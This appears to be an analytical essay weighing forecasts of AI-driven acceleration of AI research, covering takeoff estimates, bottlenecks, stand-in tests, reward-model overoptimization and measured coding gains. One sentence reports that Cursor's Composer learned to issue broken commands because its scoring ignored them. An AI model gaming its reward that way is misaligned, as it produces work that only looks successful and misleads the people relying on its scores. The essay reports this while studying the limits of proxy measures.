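Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain where the numbers come from in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. They argue that choosing experiments that are *N* times as valuable multiplies progress by *N*, regardless of the rest of the research process. The logic is sound, because in the formula above *G* rises while the length of the round stays the same. But it is unclear how far *G* can rise.

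Their first milestone is an AI system that does all the coding in AI research. They suppose that it makes coding about 100 times as fast, but expect research as a whole to go only five times as fast, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results. Most of the fivefold gain comes from using the chips better:

- putting all the chips on the most urgent project for a while (a factor of 1.5 to 3)
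- running smaller experiments where possible (1.2 to 2)
- catching bugs beforehand and stopping experiments early (1.2 to 2)
- testing more variables in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5)

The next milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", brings the speed-up to 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagine that everyone at an AI company works 30 times as fast with the same chips, so each person has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own working time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median guess was that they would progress at 60 per cent of their normal speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40 per cent because frontier research needs more computing, then extend it to 22 per cent for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22 per cent gives a speed-up of about seven. They multiply this by three for having 30 times as many researchers and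 by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then subtract something because copies of one system share the same blind spots, which leaves 26. They also tried listing separate speed-ups, as they had done for coding, but set aside the result of 417 because it felt too high.

The speed-up then grows from 25 to 250, almost entirely through better taste in choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 for choosing experiments. The forecast defines its next AI system as better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, so its taste multiplies the speed-up by 3.25², or about ten.

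This extends eight people's guesses about their colleagues to systems that nobody has built. It also assumes that each further gap above the best human is worth as much as the gap between a median researcher and a top one. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this assumption by saying they see no sharp drop in returns near the top of the human range. That is a reason to expect some further gains above that range, but it is weak evidence for the factor of at least 1,000 that they think taste alone could eventually provide.

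### The argument with Newman

Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that research consists of too many different activities for such speed-ups. In the comments he gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1 per cent of the work. In his example, AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little or no help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1 per cent of the work, so progress can become at most 100 times as fast.

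Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a "superhuman AI researcher" works 30 times as fast as a person at everything, including those ten activities. Even if it did them no better than a person, it would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. Newman answered that speed may not help where quality matters most. If AI systems choose experiments badly, even a large number of very fast ones may be of little use. Greenblatt responded that such systems would not yet be superhuman researchers by the forecast's definition.

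Newman conceded this in his follow-up, but added that such demanding milestones might take longer to reach. Under this definition, any difficulty with the last ten activities therefore still matters, but it delays the superhuman researcher's arrival instead of limiting its speed. Newman was also still unsure how quickly AI is improving at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether such speed-ups are possible with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, human data and experts.

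The concession doesn't cover delays caused by the outside world. Greenblatt limited his argument to work without an "environmental" bottleneck and said a shortage of computing power for experiments could be very important. He believed much better taste and flawless execution might make each unit of that computing power more than 100 times as useful. Lifland told Newman that he would mostly treat data collection separately from the activities that the speed-ups cover.

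Another commenter asked how an AI system would develop better taste. It would need to experience far more experiments, learn more from each one, or have enough time to reason its way from weak instincts to good choices. If it needs more experience, it would again have to wait through many rounds first. The commenter suggested that it might instead learn from existing research logs or interviews with researchers.

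### Can one kind of work make up for another?

Part of this dispute is about which formula describes research. Suppose half the work becomes *M* times as productive and the other half doesn't change. Amdahl's law then gives a speed-up of 1/(½ + ½/M), which never reaches two. METR (2026) uses a different formula, called Cobb-Douglas, to estimate what faster coding does for research:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β).

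Here *Y* is research output, *q_n* is the amount of code produced, *q_o* is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time researchers spend on coding. If code grows by a factor of *M* and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of M^β. With eight times as much code and β at one half, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. More code would raise output without limit, because in this formula plentiful code can make up for a shortage of everything else.

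Both formulas belong to a larger family, which economists call "constant elasticity of substitution". For two equal halves it reads

speed-up = (½M^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ),

where ρ expresses how well one half can replace the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies this family to AI research, with the researchers' labour and their computing power as the two inputs.

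| Value of ρ | Speed-up when M = 8 | Speed-up when M = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 1.78 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.54 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83 | 31.6 | none |

At an eightfold improvement, the last two rows are so close that they would be hard to tell apart with a noisy measurement. At a thousandfold improvement they differ by a factor of three, and the gap keeps growing after that. Today's speed-ups are therefore too modest to show whether the forecast should have a ceiling.

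Experiment choice may not fit this family. In the version with a ceiling, cleverer AI researchers can't raise the limit, because cleverness counts as extra labour, and extra labour can't make up for a shortage of computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead treat taste in choosing experiments as a multiplier on all progress, so a shortage of computing power doesn't limit the gains from better taste. Which treatment is right depends on whether better choices can keep making an experiment of a given size more informative, or whether there is a maximum it can reveal.

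People closer to the work have guessed smaller effects. FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed to the core estimates for *AI 2027*, expects the developments in that scenario to come much later than it predicts. One reason is that its forecasters see a significant bottleneck in real-world experiments, which take weeks, months or years to show what to do next. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour could get much more out of limited computing power. They guessed that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were.

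*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model from the *AI 2027* forecasters, treats computing power for experiments as a separate input to software progress. Their earlier forecast of when AI would take over coding counted only labour, and this change alone delays the predicted date by about a year. The new model defines taste as the value obtained per experiment, and estimates how fast it improves from how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on other tasks.

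They then ask what would happen if taste were the only thing improving. In the older forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. In the median case of the new model, each takes 20 per cent longer, although doublings still get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations. The model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms and has no separate limit for it. Lifland lengthened his own forecast partly for that reason.

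### Replacing the wait with a stand-in test

A team can also collect outside feedback less often by using stand-in tests, such as a simulator, a learned predictor or a short experiment, in its place. The company could test its filter against simulated spammers, or train a second model to predict which messages users would mark as junk.

Suppose it runs a real trial only in every tenth round. Ten rounds then take ten lots of computing and one two-day wait, so the wait averages 0.2 days per round. Compared with the original ten-day round, the ceiling rises from 10/2 = 5 to 10/0.2 = 50. On today's hardware the benefit is modest, since the average round shrinks only from 10 days to 8.2. With hardware 16 times as fast, it shrinks from 2.5 days to 0.7. (The stand-in test takes some computing of its own, which faster hardware also shortens.)

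The ceiling of 50 is based on the number of rounds and holds only if rounds judged by the stand-in are as good as rounds judged by users. Suppose one in 20 accepted changes harms the filter in real use, and the company throws away the whole batch when a trial fails. The chance that a batch of ten contains no harmful change is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Each trial therefore confirms an average of about six rounds instead of ten, which lowers the ceiling to about 30.

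Waiting longer between trials helps only up to about 20 rounds per trial. At that interval, the batch survives 36 per cent of the time, so the average trial confirms 7.2 rounds and the ceiling is 36. With longer intervals, the company loses more to failed batches than it gains from running fewer trials. If the stand-in passes a harmful change with probability *p*, the best interval is about 1/p rounds and the ceiling is about 5/(ep), where e is 2.718. A stand-in that is wrong one time in a hundred would allow a ceiling of about 180. The accuracy of the stand-in now sets the limit, so faster computers raise that limit only if they make the stand-in more accurate.

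Instead of discarding all ten changes, a company could test ten versions side by side, each with a different change removed. This would take another two days and ten groups of users. It works if a single change is at fault, but changes can be harmful only in combination.

### How small errors build up

Some errors are too small to make a trial fail, and the team may never notice them. Suppose the stand-in shows a gain of 1 in every round. If its errors are random and typically about 0.5, they partly cancel, and after ten rounds the total is typically off by about 1.6. If it also overstates every gain by 0.3, that error adds up, and after ten rounds the team believes it has gained 10 when the true gain is around 7.

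Searching through more candidates makes the problem worse. When a team picks the candidate with the best stand-in score, it favours both good changes and changes the stand-in overrates. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, and both follow bell curves, the team can expect half the gain it would get from a perfect test. The best of 1,000 candidates is then, on average, 1.62 standard deviations above the mean, barely more than the best of ten chosen by a perfect test.

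In that simple model, more candidates always help at least a little. Real stand-ins can do worse, as Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI found in 2022. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, so that a language model can train on their scores instead of waiting for human ratings. Collecting enough human ratings would have been impractical, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as the stand-ins.

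The researchers had a language model write *n* answers, let the small reward model pick its favourite, and checked that answer with the large one. As *n* grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. For this method the large model's score followed the formula

score = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score is highest when *d* is α/(2β). Suppose that with one such reward model, selection reaches that point at *n* = 100 answers. Choosing from ten answers then gives 86 per cent of the maximum gain, and choosing from 1,000 gives 92 per cent. Choosing from 10,000 gives only 74 per cent, despite using 100 times as much computing power as choosing from 100.

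Larger reward models could withstand more of this pressure. But reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so computing power could not replace a minimum amount of feedback. The experiment probably understates the difficulty of learning from people, who are less consistent than a reward model. In a related problem, Cursor's Composer learned to issue broken commands because the scoring ignored them.

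Simulators for robots have a similar weakness. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position, entirely in simulation. The program got about 100 years of practice in 50 hours, roughly 17,500 times as fast as practice on a real hand. In simulation it typically managed 50 turns in a row without dropping the block, the most the test allowed. On the physical hand, the median over ten attempts was 13.

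Even that result required the researchers to vary the friction, weights and other properties of the simulated world at random, so that the program couldn't rely on any one version of it. Without the variation, the program learned the task in about three years of simulated practice, but the physical hand's median was zero. Training with the variation took about 30 times as much practice, and the program then partly succeeded on the real hand. In this case extra computing power did make the simulation a more useful stand-in. But the researchers still had to test each new version on the real hand to find out how much had carried over.

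### How much outside data a better learner would need

Building any stand-in requires outside data, and checking it requires more. The amount depends on sample efficiency, which is how few examples a system needs to learn something. If future AI systems can learn from very few examples, a little outside feedback could support many rounds of improvement.

Transformer's article on data bottlenecks describes how optimists expect AI to get more improvement from each round of feedback. They expect AI to take over its own research first, where programs can check code automatically and experts are close at hand. It would then invent a much more efficient way of learning, practise in digital environments, and need only a small sample of real tasks to confirm that the method works elsewhere. Sceptics object that today's models need realistic training data to understand messy real situations, but don't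 understand those situations well enough to generate the data themselves. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field.

Forethought gives the fullest version of the optimists' case, which distinguishes a trained model from the learning method that produced it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train networks for both games. Researchers developed the Transformer, a network design, for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savannah and now use it to study string theory. Forethought argues that an efficient learning method discovered on digital tasks would probably work on physical ones too, especially since developers could deliberately look for methods that transfer. They could develop methods on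 coding and mathematics, test them on accounting software and video games, and keep only those that still work.

These examples support the claim that learning methods transfer much more strongly than the claim that little outside data is enough. AlphaZero learned each game by playing millions of games against itself, which it could do because the rules of chess and Go are a perfect simulator. When researchers first applied the Transformer to images, it needed more training images than older designs to do equally well. Humans are the only example of both transferring learning methods and needing little outside data. They prove that such learning is possible, but we can't infer from them how soon anyone will build it.

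Forethought admits much of this. It estimates that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, and says it is unclear how much their sample efficiency has improved over time. It hopes for progress from better training methods, systems that learn while they work, synthetic data and entirely new designs. It also thinks a shortage of data could plausibly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

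The sceptics also rely on untested premises. Patel estimates what today's methods would need, but Forethought argues that AI research will replace those methods. Tom Reed is also guessing when he predicts that the first attempt to learn from recordings of factory workers would fail. A useful test would be to count how many real-world attempts a method developed only on digital tasks needs to learn a physical task. OpenAI's robot hand suggests that this kind of transfer may be difficult, but it doesn't settle the matter because OpenAI was transferring a trained skill rather than a way of learning.

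If the method does transfer, Forethought expects the data to arrive quickly. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras, giving AI over 300 years of experience within four months. Companies might refuse because such records often set them apart from competitors. Forethought replies that AI developers could pay a company more than its records are worth to it, or train a system that only that company may use. It concedes that distrust, employees' resistance and the law could still be obstacles.

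Recording more people provides samples sooner, but the outcomes still take just as long to arrive. A thousand shop managers recorded for four months would supply 300 years' worth of decisions, but the recordings would not show how any of them had turned out a year later. Old accounts could supply some of the missing outcomes, but not for a product or method that an AI system had just invented.

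## When the loop speeds up its own work

In most of the earlier examples, hardware improved independently of the loop, and faster hardware shortened only the compute-bound part of each round. A loop can also speed itself up. If AI systems find a training method that needs half the computation, every later experiment needs less computation, and the systems trained with it may also be better researchers. Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and on how much each one speeds up research. The delay before an improvement speeds up research then limits the pace.

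### How much harder the next improvement is

The best-known measurement of diminishing returns to research concerns Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that doubling chip density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling at the same pace because the industry kept adding researchers.

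Sunehag (2026) notes in *From Grind to Grasp* that Bloom and his co-authors found the same pattern across a range of industries, products and firms. Even when each comparable improvement takes more work than the last, progress can speed up if the amount of work done per year grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

Bloom's chip data run from 1971 to 2014, or about 21.5 doublings at two years each. The research needed per doubling rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. If designers thought twice as fast after each doubling, the second doubling would take 1.14 years instead of one, the third would take 0.65 years instead of half a year, and so on. The whole speed explosion would take about 4.7 years instead of four.

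If everything else in the argument held, diminishing returns on this scale would barely delay the explosion. Diminishing returns would stop the acceleration only if each doubling took at least twice as much research as the one before.

AI software may be much closer to that limit than chips were. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives examples of easy gains that researchers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. At those rates, each doubling of efficiency takes about twice as much research as the last.

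### Multiplying elasticities around a loop

Cunningham and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test. In their model, better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI systems more capable, which speeds up research if those systems take part in it.

The second effect passes through two links, and the elasticities of the links multiply. Suppose that algorithms 1 per cent more efficient make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.6 per cent. The whole path then contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Adding the direct effect gives

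total elasticity = direct effect + (capability → discovery) × (algorithms → capability).

If the total is above one, the technology's percentage growth rate rises as the technology improves, so the acceleration sustains itself. The rate stays constant if the total is exactly one and falls if the total is below one.

For chips, the direct effect is about 0.8, because each doubling takes 14 per cent more research than the last. There is almost no second path with human designers, so a fixed number of them would make slower and slower progress. If the designers run on the chips and everything they do speeds up in proportion, the second path adds 1, for a total of 1.8.

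A step that doesn't speed up reduces the second path. If waiting takes up a share *w* of each round, chips that are 1 per cent faster make rounds only (1 − w) per cent more frequent. Suppose also that harder ideas mean more rounds per doubling, each with its own wait. The total is then 0.8 + (1 − w). For a round that starts with eight days of computing and two of waiting, it falls as follows:

| Hardware speed-up | Waiting share | Total elasticity |
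|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 16 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 64 | 94% | 0.9 |

This loop accelerates for about four doublings and then begins to slow down, although ideas are getting harder at the same rate as before.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result for software. Suppose that training a model requires two calculations with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, and that AI can improve only the second. Their costs add, so overall efficiency *A* follows

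1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

The elasticity of *A* with respect to *A*₂ is A₁/(A₁ + A₂), which is the second calculation's share of the total compute. If both calculations use the same amount of compute at first, that share is one half. Once AI has made the second calculation ten times as efficient, the total compute has fallen by 45 per cent, and the second calculation accounts for only 9 per cent of the remainder. Further work on it achieves little, so an acceleration that looked lasting turns out to be temporary.

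A spurt can also end because there is little room left to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will probably help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

An AI system may also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other things. It could become far better at speeding up training but improve more slowly at practical work elsewhere because of a shortage of data. Users might then notice little change even as the research loop accelerated.

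### Where AI research stands against the threshold

To estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. They rewrite their condition as

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The first factor is about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. The last is about 6.5, so making algorithms *e* (about 2.7) times as efficient adds 6.5 points. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. One point separates two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

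To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume the older model gave engineers no clear speed-up, and for the recent models they use a fourfold speed-up from a survey of Anthropic's own staff. Four to the power of 1/16 is 1.09, so each point added about 9 per cent. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

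This suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the answer depends heavily on an uncertain input. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. If research effort still triples each year, these give very different thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (basic training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
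| 2.5 times (basic training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the estimate used) | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times (all methods together) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how large that share is.

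The 9 per cent figure is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and working faster at one's own tasks doesn't speed up all of research by the same amount. But 9 per cent is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight, each of those added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

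Another weakness is the assumption that better algorithms raise capability just as more training compute does. Evidence suggests that many past improvements work best in very large training runs, so they would help less if compute stopped growing. Forethought considers a case where algorithms improve only half as fast with constant training compute, and says this "could very plausibly block" an explosion driven by software. Halving the return to research would double the threshold to about 31 per cent.

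The test also leaves out feedback loops in which more capable AI earns revenue that pays for more chips and data. These could raise the total above one, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

In October 2026, Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, made a newer estimate that separates two kinds of progress. AI can take over a larger share of research tasks, or it can do its existing tasks with less computing power. Efficiency gains alone eventually leave the remaining human tasks as the bottleneck, while taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same chips over more work. The slower of the two therefore limits overall progress, and both need a return above one for the loop to speed up its own work.

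The central estimate is 3.45 for the first kind and 1.07 for the second, but the likely ranges are 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain values at random many times, progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the draws. That share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

The 49 per cent figure leaves out some obstacles. Tadepalli does not model a shortage of computing power for experiments or training, and the model lets the share of tasks that only people can do keep shrinking towards zero. If some fixed share always had to wait for people or physical tests, the first return would eventually fall to zero, however high it started.

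### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

If AI supplies plenty of researchers but the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets less computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can make up for that by studying how AI companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by buying so much more computing per employee that its share of their spending rose, that suggests computing and researchers can replace each other fairly easily.

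There is a ceiling on what extra labour can do if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is below one, but not if it is above one. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which means that a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing was associated with about 2.6 per cent more computing per employee.

But research may depend more on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models than on its total computing. Those models grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, even as computing got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu took this into account, their estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

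When the elasticity is below one, progress can explode only if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. If improvements did get easier, even a fixed human staff would eventually set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Whether a software explosion is possible in their model therefore depends largely on which of their two versions is used.

The data, 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, cannot settle that choice. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a company divided its computing between research and training, OpenAI's from 2024, so they applied it to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the second version depends on how that number changed. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

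The second version still raises a problem for Eth and Davidson's argument that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of a frontier training run, better software makes both more effective by the same factor, so the number of experiments doesn't change. To effectively get more experiments from the same chips, AI researchers would need a lasting improvement in their ability to predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. Even then, Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work side by side would apply.

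### How long a gain takes to come back

The elasticity test shows whether a loop accelerates but says little about how fast. In Burtsev's model, that depends partly on the delay τ before an improvement speeds up later research, and partly on the reproduction number

R = χa/σ,

where *a* is how much an improvement could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and release, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The name recalls epidemics, in which an infection spreads if each case causes more than one other. If *R* is above one, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below one, they fade.

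For example, if a/σ is 2 and three-quarters of the potential gain survives, *R* is 1.5. If reviewers fall behind and only half of it survives, *R* drops to 1 and the growth stops, even if the AI is just as good at research.

More computing power can raise research throughput without changing *R*, because everyone makes progress faster but also runs into harder problems sooner. With unlimited throughput, a small lead grows at the rate ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay. If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the rate is about 0.81 per year and the lead doubles in about ten months. If the delay is three months, the lead doubles in about five.

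This table gives solutions to Burtsev's equation for lower throughputs and shows how the limit takes effect. At the starting pace used here, a lead would shrink to 37 per cent of its size in a year without any feedback. *R* is again 1.5.

| Research throughput | Doubling time with a 6-month delay | Doubling time with a 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 14 months |
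| 10 | 12 months | 7 months |
| Unlimited | 10 months | 5 months |

At the lowest throughput, doubling throughput helps more than halving the delay. At ten times that throughput, even unlimited research saves only about two months in either column, while halving the delay saves five.

These doubling times describe small deviations from the path that AI progress would otherwise have taken, not AI's total capability. If a new tool puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would have been, for example, the model describes how that lead grows while conditions stay about the same. A laboratory can still make rapid progress with *R* below one if it spends heavily on research.

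*R* also does not have to stay above one. Burtsev considers a research approach with a limited number of discoveries to make, where *R* must eventually fall as they run out. In an illustrative scenario with no feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach human-level ability and 96 to reach superintelligence. Weak feedback, with *R* always below one, shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. The strongest feedback shortens them to 4.5 and just under five years. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns, not to forecast dates, but the weak case shows that a loop can shorten the timeline substantially without ever becoming self-amplifying.

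Laboratories that learn from one another can also amplify gains together even if none could alone. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and each pass on gains worth another 0.4 to the other, their combined reproduction number is 1.2. Their combined lead grows more slowly the longer sharing takes.

### Delays that stretch and delays that stay fixed

Forethought claims that data bottlenecks would not stop an acceleration. In its example, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A bottleneck might lengthen these steps to six months and 1.5 months. The second step would still take a quarter as long as the first, as it would with any delay that lengthened both steps by the same proportion.

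A fixed wait of two months also lengthens the first step to six months, but the second becomes three. If every later step would otherwise take a quarter as long as the one before, the sequences continue like this:

| Step | No bottleneck (months) | Each step 50% longer (months) | Two extra months per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 2.06 |

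Infinitely many steps would take just over five months without a bottleneck and eight months with the proportional one. With the fixed wait, every step takes at least two months, so the total time has no limit. Forethought's statement is still literally true, since each step is shorter than the last, but the steps soon shorten by too little to matter. The first step takes the same time with either bottleneck, so a developer could not tell from its length alone which one applies.

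The effect of the fixed wait depends on how many steps are needed. If two steps are enough for superintelligence, the wait lengthens the process from five months to nine, which is still very fast. Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks more than doubled the length of the explosion, and the increase here is 1.8-fold. But over ten steps, the wait would make the process almost five times as long.

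Most of the bottlenecks that Forethought examines are proportional. For example, AI learned existing techniques from millions of human-written explanations and examples, which new techniques would lack. AI would have to produce its own training material, but it could do so faster as it improved. Producing this material mainly takes computation, as does making up for the lack of human experts who are better than the AI.

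Forethought also has a good reason to expect few delays from outside the company in AI research. The AI has to learn to do AI research, so the company can observe its failures and test corrections in its own data centre. This reason is weaker for work that must be tested on ordinary users or physical equipment. Some computation may also act as a fixed delay. Forethought accepts that retraining could slow the explosion much more than it estimates if developers can't spread the work over enough chips.

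### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In his 2026 post *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI models are becoming central to building their successors. But he says a runaway loop needs models to keep improving themselves, each generation to bring larger gains than the last, and the process to run without losing efficiency. He doubts these conditions will hold.

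One reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model that predicts text more accurately is also not always more useful. Lambert writes that in the later stages of training, over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were very excited about software that would design machine learning models automatically, but it never changed his job.

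He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day. The agents are so alike that they tend to suggest the same solutions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment that supports this. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding gains at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent.

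Lambert's remaining friction, which he calls minor compared with the others, comes from money and company politics. People will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips, and he doubts that a company would hand all of that to machines.

Lambert's requirement that a runaway loop lose no efficiency is too strict. In Burtsev's terms, a loop whose reproduction number would be 1.5 without losses can lose up to a third of every gain before amplification stops, so a lossy loop can still run away. Lambert is right only if the losses are large or grow as the loop speeds up. His point about running ever more agents is the best argument that they will grow.

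The strongest replies came from readers of Interconnects. One asked whether the friction was permanent or "just today's bottleneck", since models might get better at dividing research into parallel tasks. Part of Lambert's argument depends on a person running out of tasks to hand out, but an AI that can plan research would not need a person to assign them. Lambert expects the models to run into the same problem, but doesn't show that this would happen at the same point. Another reader pointed to work that can be checked easily and with few resources. If much of AI research can take that form, a company could put huge numbers of agents on it without much friction.

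Lambert replied to a related comment that models are "quite awful" at creating useful training data, though good at getting the most out of existing data. That may not be true of future models. His stronger answer, in the post itself, is that a better score doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Agents can check within minutes whether a change makes training faster, but they have to wait until people have used the resulting model to find out whether it helps them get more done.

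## What measurements of AI development show

AI coding tools have greatly sped up one step of software development, so software companies are a good place to test how much a faster step speeds up the whole process. A useful measurement has to cover both that step and the finished product, but most published figures cover only the step.

### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured both. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that write code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone and return a finished change.

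They counted commits (small bundles of saved changes), pull requests (requests for colleagues to check changes and merge them into the main code), repositories (one for each project) and releases (packaged versions for users). With all three kinds of tool, commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

Amdahl's law can be run backwards to estimate how much of the work the tools sped up. If a part of the work becomes *m* times as fast and the whole becomes *S* times as fast, that part originally took up a share

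f = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/m).

With *m* = 2.8 and *S* = 1.3, the share is 36 per cent, which puts the ceiling on the whole at 1.56 times its original speed. But the answer changes if another count represents the sped-up part:

| Count used for the sped-up part | Increase | Implied share of the work | Ceiling on the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 24% | 1.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 31% | 1.5 times |
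| Commits | 2.8 times | 36% | 1.6 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 38% | 1.6 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times | 69% | 3.3 times |

There are other reasons to treat 1.6 as an illustration and not a measured limit. Amdahl's law describes how long a fixed amount of work takes, but these figures are counts of output per week. Developers may make more commits partly because they spend more of the week coding. Each release may also contain more than it used to, as in Gustafson's law, in which case the number of releases understates the gain.

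The figures of 2.8 and 1.3 cover different tools. Agents that work alone cannot publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues report no effect on releases for them. Without those agents, commits rise by a factor of about 2.45, which gives a share of 39 per cent and a ceiling of 1.64. Sampling error matters more than this difference in tools. If the errors in the separate estimates are independent, the true increase in releases is probably between 21 and 40 per cent, and the ceiling between 1.4 and 1.8.

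Demirer and colleagues fit a model of their own in which every level combines the output of the level below with human effort. If output below grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, output at the next level grows by

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

They chose the numbers in this formula to match the effects of autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines of code. Unlimited lines of code would multiply the number of files by 1.59. The gain then shrinks as files become commits, commits become pull requests, and so on, and after five such steps releases increase by only 9.5 per cent. Autocomplete made developers produce 3.28 times as many lines, for which the formula predicts 9.1 per cent more releases. In this model, writing code infinitely fast would therefore add less than half a percentage point to the increase in releases predicted for autocomplete.

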